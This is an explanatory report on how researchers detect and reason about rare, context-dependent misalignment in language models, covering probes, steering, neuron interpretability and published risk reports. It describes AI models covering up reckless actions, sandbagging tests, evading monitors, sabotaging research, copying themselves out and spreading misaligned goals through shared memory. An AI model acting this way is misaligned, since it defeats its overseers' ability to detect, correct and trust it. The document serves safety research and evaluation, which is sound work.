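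The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports progress for networks with random weights. The method starts with a formula for the input distribution, in this case a bell curve. It calculates the approximate distribution of values in the first layer, uses that to approximate the next layer's, and so on to the output.

An exact calculation can give a badly wrong forecast if it assumes the wrong input distribution. For example, if the input to one of the switches described earlier, which replace negative values with zero, follows a standard bell curve, the switch's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation is more accurate than averaging over 10,000 random inputs, which would typically be off by about 0.006. But if the real inputs centre on 1 instead of 0, the correct average is about 1.08.

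For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. N samples would usually include no events that rare.

Trained networks are much harder, because training creates specific patterns that the method's approximations ignore. The Alignment Research Center says that matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough even on one 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, its collection of small trained models.

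If the method can be extended to large trained models, the group hopes to catch a deceptive model during training even if it behaves well on every training input. Developers could also train a model to lower its calculated probability of a disaster that never came up in training. Since they wouldn't have to collect inputs, they could repeat the calculation for many possible future input distributions. However, they would still need a formula for each distribution, and nobody has one for the requests a billion people will make.

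### Probes and anomaly detectors

A probe gives each input a score

s(x) = w · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of activations and w is a list of weights that researchers choose, often by comparing good and bad examples. The probe raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. An anomaly detector needs no bad examples. One common version measures how far an activation is from the average μ of ordinary inputs, allowing for their usual spread Σ:

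D(x)² = (a(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)

With only one activation, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

In both cases, the threshold depends on the inputs used to set it. Suppose scores on ordinary inputs follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above the mean. About 32 in a million ordinary inputs will cause a false alarm, or 32,000 a day if there are a billion inputs a day. If new users or a new scaffold raise all the scores by one standard deviation, there will be 1.35 million false alarms a day. Operators would probably then raise the threshold, which would make the detector miss more real failures.

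An anomaly detector also responds to unusual activations rather than to failures themselves, so it might flag a harmless new slang word or file format and miss a failure triggered by ordinary words. A probe avoids this problem only if the failure it is meant to detect resembles the examples used to construct w.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested whether a general direction in activation space could control backdoors. They built the direction from six questions in an Anthropic post about probes that catch "sleeper agents", models with hidden harmful behaviour. This method doesn't require the trigger. They then tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the activations along this direction.

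The general direction worked no better than random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The general direction might still work as an alarm, because activations can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. But the result is a reason not to assume that a general direction captures whatever sets off an unknown backdoor.

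Individual neurons could serve as detectors without training on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The test covered text that was itself harmful, but a trigger may look harmless, and then a detector has to respond to what the model is about to do.

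### Making a model treat a test as real

Steering changes activations while the model is running:

a′ = a − c · v

Here v is a direction associated with some idea, and c controls the size of the change. If v represents being in a test, subtracting it might make the model behave more as it would in real use. This could make up for one missing input feature, the overall impression that an input is genuine.

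In its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested, which modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The company had no direct evidence that the technique would reveal misalignment a model was hiding.

If misbehaviour increases modestly when researchers suppress a model's representation of being tested, this could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or that the change disrupted its normal behaviour, including its usual caution. Comparing the result with random changes of the same size helps separate these explanations. Suppose misbehaviour rises from 2% to 4% when researchers suppress the representation, but also rises to 3.5% when they make random changes. Most of the increase would then have little to do with suspicion. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the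 damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a good benchmark score doesn't rule out disruption.

If steering produced no increase, that would also be hard to interpret. Researchers might have found the wrong direction, or only part of the right one. Steering can at most change what a model infers from its input. If a failure depends on an actual signature from a bank, making the model treat a test as real won't supply that signature.

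### How readable are single neurons?

Researchers long believed that they couldn't understand a network by studying one neuron at a time, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. So they turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break activations down into simpler features. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computations with as few active neurons as features.

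In October, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many responses that seem unrelated developed gradually. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

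Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. Even if the percentages are right, the remaining 2% of the poles is still a large number, about 65,000, because the model has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from November, tested descriptions of neurons in a newer model. AI agents studied the neurons and described them in words. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

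That last result is the most relevant to unseen inputs, because the descriptions correctly predicted the effect of text outside the sample. But someone who uses a description to write new text is exploring the neuron's known function, and may never discover a second one. The paper's appendix includes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado mode", which a description based on a smaller sample might have left out.

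Work at Anthropic has similar limits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John. Looking at a neuron's output can therefore explain a puzzling set of inputs. They also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, but that is little evidence about events that occur once in a million.

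### From readable neurons to unseen inputs

The disagreement over these results is partly about what counts as understanding. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Hilton thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch. A 90% success rate at labelling neurons doesn't contradict Hilton's figure, because researchers could label every neuron in a model and still be unable to predict when it will fail.

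The neuron studies also rely on average inputs. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But the switched-off activations could be essential on one passage in a million without noticeably affecting that average. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire with an argument centered on the choice of prompts, and notes that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate problems in situations nobody expected.

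Larger models may also be harder to understand completely, because an auditor has more neurons to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their average error within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, although they made up a smaller share of its total (21.5%, compared with 37.9%).

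To use the descriptions to make claims about unseen inputs, researchers would have to show that the descriptions are nearly complete. Suppose each of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles has only a 1 in 10 million chance of firing strongly on a given input for a reason its description leaves out. If these events are independent, about 28% of inputs will contain at least one. Most would be harmless, but researchers couldn't tell which from the descriptions alone. Checking a single pole to that standard by random sampling would take about 30 million inputs with no such event, and the result would hold only for the distribution those inputs came from.

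Researchers could avoid this sampling by deriving from the weights every condition that makes a neuron fire, then bounding how much the unexplained parts could change the output. That would be a proof of the kind Gross and colleagues wrote for tiny transformers. Less ambitiously, researchers could use the descriptions to choose tests. If neurons that promote insecure code also respond to a certain phrase, testers can put the phrase in a prompt and check whether the model actually writes insecure code.

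### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

Internal evidence is becoming more important because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring activations directly.

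As with repeated searches, a second method adds little if it misses the same failures as the first. Let s be the probability that the trigger appears anywhere in the test inputs. If it does, suppose a behavioural test detects the failure with probability b and a probe with probability k, independently. Together their detection power is

s · (1 − (1 − b)(1 − k))

If b and k are both 70% and s is 10%, total detection power is 9.1%. A perfect probe would raise it only to 10%, because neither method can find the fault unless the trigger appears. If the auditor also compares the weights with an earlier version's, and this has a 30% chance of finding the fault whether or not the trigger appears, total detection power rises to about 36%. A method that doesn't need the trigger can therefore add more than a perfect probe would, even if it usually misses the fault. If the failure was 10% likely to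 exist beforehand, a clean result from the first two methods lowers that to 9.2%, and a clean result from all three lowers it to 6.6%.

Probes and similar tools are more useful when the trigger does appear but the behaviour is ambiguous. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a behavioural test alone, these cases would have counted as ordinary good conduct.

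The training rewarded accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the team checked its case studies with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. These checks matter more because the describing and reconstructing models both start as copies of the model under study. If that model has a blind spot, the copies may share it, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

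After release, monitors that read activations can examine inputs that testers never had, so testers don't need to have found the trigger beforehand. However, the alarm threshold is still based on older inputs, and the first alarm may come only when the model is already failing. To find out how many failures the monitor misses, someone has to check a random sample of the cases it didn't flag. If reviewers use the same activations to pick cases, they are likely to miss the same failures.

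## How do published risk reports argue about rare misalignment?

In a risk report, an AI developer argues publicly that its models are unlikely to cause serious harm. The argument has to cover inputs that nobody has tested, so counts of past failures are not enough. Developers also make claims about what a model could do if it misbehaved and about whether anyone would stop it.

Anthropic's confidence in its argument has fallen. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised its rating to "low".

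These ratings cover only the most serious harms. Anthropic is mainly concerned that a model with broad access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later disaster more likely. For example, the model might sabotage safety research, poison the training data of a future model, or copy itself to outside computers. A single successful attempt might be enough, so even a very low failure rate would not show that the model is safe.

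### What Anthropic relied on in April

In April, Anthropic argued that Claude Mythos Preview was unlikely to attempt such an action and that the company's monitoring and security would probably stop an attempt. Audits can easily miss misalignment confined to narrow contexts, so Anthropic relied relatively more on monitored use by its own staff to find it.

Anthropic had good reason to value evidence from internal use, because the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview came up during employees' complex work rather than in the company's tests. These versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases they seemed to cover up what they had done. But internal use can reveal a failure that the tests missed only when that failure happens, and Anthropic did not know how risky the model was when it first let employees use it.

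Internal use also covers only the inputs that employees produce, and Anthropic acknowledged that a new tool or scaffold could bring out harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before. Months of internal use without observed harmful behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about how a model will behave when it first uses a new tool.

Anthropic also argued that narrow misalignment is less worrying because a model that rarely misbehaves can help supervise other models, provided that their failures are independent. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 10,000 tasks, and a second copy that reviews its work overlooks misbehaviour 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, misbehaviour gets past the reviewer once in 100 million tasks. But the reviewer reads much of the same text as the first copy, and if that text contains a trigger that affects both, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

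In the original April document, Anthropic said it believed it had an achievable path to keeping risks low. In a revised version, it claims an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the failure modes it had identified in Mythos Preview. The revised claim does not cover any narrow misalignment that nobody has found.

### Claim 4 and its premises

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had summed up its alignment assessment as showing no dangerous coherent goals and "limited context-dependent misalignment". The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), deals separately with misalignment that the company has not discovered. It distinguishes known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that depends on context. For each, the risk is

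probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Claim 4 of the report covers the first two factors for context-dependent misalignment. The claim is that "expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low", where "severe" means the misalignment could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists. Claim 5, that catastrophic harm is likely to be mitigated, covers the last factor.

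Anthropic makes a stronger claim about pervasive misalignment, that it is very unlikely to exist. Under Claim 4, a model may well have some severe misalignment with a narrow trigger, as long as the expected harm is small. Anthropic also says it is less confident in Claim 4 than in the claim about pervasive misalignment.

| Premise | What it concerns | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models with similar training showed no severe misalignment | Frequency | New kinds of input, or a change in training |
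| Researchers who tried to create misaligned models found that severe misalignment didn't arise easily or subtly | Frequency | More capable models that learn differently |
| Ordinary training is unlikely to have produced severe misalignment unnoticed | Frequency | A trigger that never came up in training |
| Audits and internal use revealed none | Frequency | A trigger missing from both |
| Models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight | Capability | A more capable model, or one that hides its ability in tests |
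| A catastrophe would require more successful steps than current models can manage | Capability | A more reliable model, or better tools |
| Staff would probably notice and stop the harm in time | Mitigation | An attempt that nobody monitors, or harm that nobody can reverse |

All the frequency premises depend on which inputs came up. They are weaker for context-dependent misalignment than for pervasive misalignment, because a narrow trigger may be missing from every source of evidence. Mowshowitz considers the argument for Claim 4 weak and mostly an appeal to the company's experience, but he thinks the claim is probably true if only catastrophic harm counts.

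Anthropic says that several other claims in the report would fail without the premise about evading oversight. If models can't hide what they are doing, a lack of warning signs is evidence that nothing is wrong. This inference works well for pervasive misalignment, which would have had many chances to appear. It works less well for misalignment that has a narrow trigger, because even a model that can't hide anything will show no sign of misalignment until the trigger occurs.

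### Why capability limits matter so much

A claim about capability can hold for every input, like a worst-case bound. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan under any circumstances, it doesn't matter which message might make it try, how often users send that message, or whether testers thought of it. But the claim is an estimate rather than a proof, and it no longer applies once the developer trains a more capable model.

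Anthropic's April tests show how it estimates these limits. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a hidden side task while doing its assigned work. When Mythos Preview wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded unnoticed only about 3.8% of the time, but earlier models did so about 0% of the time. Anthropic also considered whether a model could escape detection by misbehaving extremely rarely. It asked models to take a harmless action at a set low rate, and none of them could do it under realistic conditions without an obvious source of randomness.

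The second test has little bearing on accidental triggers. The inputs determine when a model with such a trigger misbehaves, so the model doesn't have to choose. Its inability to hide would matter only once it had started misbehaving and monitors had a chance to see what it was doing. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately done badly on these tests.

The argument that a catastrophe takes many steps can weaken quickly as models improve. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps that must all succeed, each with the same independent chance of success.

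| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

A model whose success rate on each step of a ten-step plan improves from 60% to 90% becomes nearly 60 times as likely to complete the plan, even if its misalignment is exactly as rare as before. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and propensities will change suddenly with scale.

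It also lists the limitation that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. These errors would multiply, so if such misalignment were ten times as likely to have escaped notice as Anthropic thinks and did ten times as much damage, the expected harm would be 100 times the company's estimate.

### Would repeated attempts give a model away?

Anthropic's main argument about mitigation concerns harm that people could still reverse. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would fall within monitored activity, the monitoring would probably detect at least one, and staff would then respond. If each attempt has an independent probability q of leading to an effective response, the probability that at least one of k attempts does so is

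1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 30%, the chance of an effective response is 30% after one attempt, 51% after two, and 97% after ten. The argument is therefore strongest for misalignment that appears often. A rare trigger might produce only one attempt before the harm is done.

Several attempts may also go unnoticed for the same reason. In the 2026 hacking incident involving Mythos 5, the model's reasoning led a monitor to treat the environment as simulated. If the same misunderstanding affects every attempt, ten attempts may be barely more likely to prompt a response than one.

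Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself to outside computers and operating there. In these cases, the company can't count on learning from a first successful attempt. Mowshowitz finds its case for stopping such an escape unconvincing. For harm that starts with customers' use of the models, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", although it considers this harm less likely than harm from internal use. Customers are also the most likely to supply inputs that Anthropic's employees never would.

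The list of eight routes to catastrophe has a similar gap. Anthropic argues that the list is sufficient because it covers the plausible routes it could think of. Mowshowitz objects that the company worked out its defences with these routes in mind, so good defences against them are weak evidence about routes it did not foresee. The list would be better evidence if someone else had drawn it up after the defences were in place, much as developers test a model on data kept out of its training.

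### From "very low" to "low"

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic repeated the explanation in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. According to the August report, its claims together imply that the covered risk is "very low". Anthropic chose "low" instead because it had become less certain of its reasoning.

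A calculation with invented figures shows why such doubts matter. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. With a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. At 10%, it is about 11 in 10,000, nearly double, and 92% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Better evidence for the individual claims would hardly change the total unless it also lowered the chance that the argument is unsound.

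The incidents gave Anthropic good reason for doubt. It had no warning from its audits of behaviour that severe, which weakens the frequency premises. Its staff also didn't notice that supposedly isolated tests were connected to the internet until events at OpenAI prompted them to review old transcripts. Mowshowitz asks why readers should trust the company to notice a misbehaving model when it had missed this. An OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment arises only when researchers deliberately train for it.

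The new rating came before much of the detailed evidence. The August report has a coverage date of July 15, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests when it published the report. Anthropic's own study of the four incidents, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed in September.

Mowshowitz also points out that the overall rating could hardly have stayed at "very low" in any case, because total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. The August report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that someone inserts during training, as "low".

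### METR's review

The outside evaluator METR agreed with the rating but not with much of the argument for it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models had limited capabilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

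METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a company's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating only reduces the chance of high risk from 20% to about 14%. These figures are invented, but they show why METR could agree with the conclusion of Anthropic's report and still give the report little weight.

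Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. The METR reviewers saw them and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore tend to overestimate the support for the mitigation premise.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not independently investigate the models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during publication. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

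METR's main reason for agreeing with the rating doesn't depend on knowing which inputs trigger misalignment, so it avoids the main weakness of the frequency premises. But it wouldn't apply to a sufficiently capable successor, even if that model were misaligned no more often. The company would then need better evidence about frequency or mitigation, where METR found Anthropic's case lacking.

### How much of the risk lies in rare inputs?

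Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment the more dangerous kind. In November 2026, Rohan Subramani questioned that ordering in a discussion with other researchers, which he posted online under the name RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* "X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. He made three claims:

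- On the vast majority of inputs, current AI systems aim for a sensible compromise between their developers' wishes and their users'. He was about 90% confident of this.
- This will remain true up to early superintelligence, meaning the first systems far more capable than people. He gave this about 80%, assuming that the first claim is true.
- Even then, misalignment on the remaining tiny minority of inputs would leave a more than 10% chance of existential catastrophe. He believed this but saw about a 20% chance that he would change his mind within six months.

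His first two figures together imply a 72% chance that early superintelligent systems will behave as intended on nearly all inputs. Most of the danger from misalignment might then come from inputs that ordinary testing is unlikely to include.

Not everyone accepts that current models are mostly aligned. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These failures could affect a small share of all inputs but a large share of the work that people will hand over to advanced systems, so whether Subramani's "vast majority" holds depends on how one weights the inputs.

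The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded by asking whether the first claim would also be true of slaves. An enslaved person might follow orders in nearly every situation and still have entirely different goals, which would show only when they had a real chance of escape. By analogy, a model that behaves well on most inputs may not be aligned even on those inputs.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with Subramani's third claim. He thought most of the risk comes from AI systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, although rare misalignment could substantially increase the chance of getting such systems. He suggested the question might depend on whether rare misalignment more than doubles the risk, and guessed, without much confidence, that it does not.

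Doubling is the natural dividing line. If rare misalignment multiplies the total risk by m, then eliminating it would remove a share of

(m − 1)/m

This is a third of the risk if m is 1.5, half if m is 2, and two-thirds if m is 3. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how to assign the risk. Suppose a model that is nearly always aligned poisons its successor's training data once, and the successor is consistently misaligned. The resulting catastrophe would belong to both categories, and fixing the rare failure would have prevented it.

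The number of inputs that cause misalignment matters less than whether those inputs also give the AI an opportunity to do serious damage. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI system could successfully go rogue. Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. On this view, a developer could tolerate some strange behaviour elsewhere but would need very high reliability on dangerous inputs.

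Suppose 1 in a million inputs is dangerous, and a service handles a billion inputs a day. If a model is misaligned on 1 in 10,000 inputs, independently of whether they are dangerous, it will be misaligned on a dangerous input about once every ten days. A model that is misaligned on every dangerous input and no others would be misaligned 100 times less often overall, but it would be misaligned on a dangerous input 1,000 times a day.

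Anthropic's case for worrying less about narrow misalignment assumes that the second pattern is uncommon. In April, it argued that a narrow trigger need not coincide with the best opportunities for harm, but acknowledged that the two might be correlated. One reason to expect a correlation, raised by Kokotajlo's question, is that a model with hidden goals would act on them when it had a real opportunity. There is less reason to expect one if the triggers are accidental. A developer can't tell which pattern it faces from the overall failure rate, so it needs tests or other evidence about the dangerous situations.

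Rare misalignment can also become common after release. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an otherwise aligned model might adopt misaligned goals in some contexts, and that these goals could then spread during deployment. A model could, for example, leave notes in a shared memory that influence later sessions. Suppose each affected session affects R others on average, as in a simple model of an epidemic. If R is below 1, one initial case leads to an average total of

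1/(1 − R)

affected sessions. That is 2 sessions when R is 0.5 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until someone intervenes or no susceptible sessions remain. A measured failure rate of 1 in a million would then describe only how often the process starts.

Anthropic recognised in April that narrow misalignment could become coordinated across contexts if it gained enough control over later inputs, or if the same trigger appeared in many contexts. Redwood Research considers such spread the most plausible near-term route to consistently hostile AI. It expects that, without better mitigations, this spread will soon prevent companies from arguing convincingly that they have avoided consistently hostile AI. It judged that Anthropic's report on Mythos dealt with the problem reasonably well and that other current risk reports did not.
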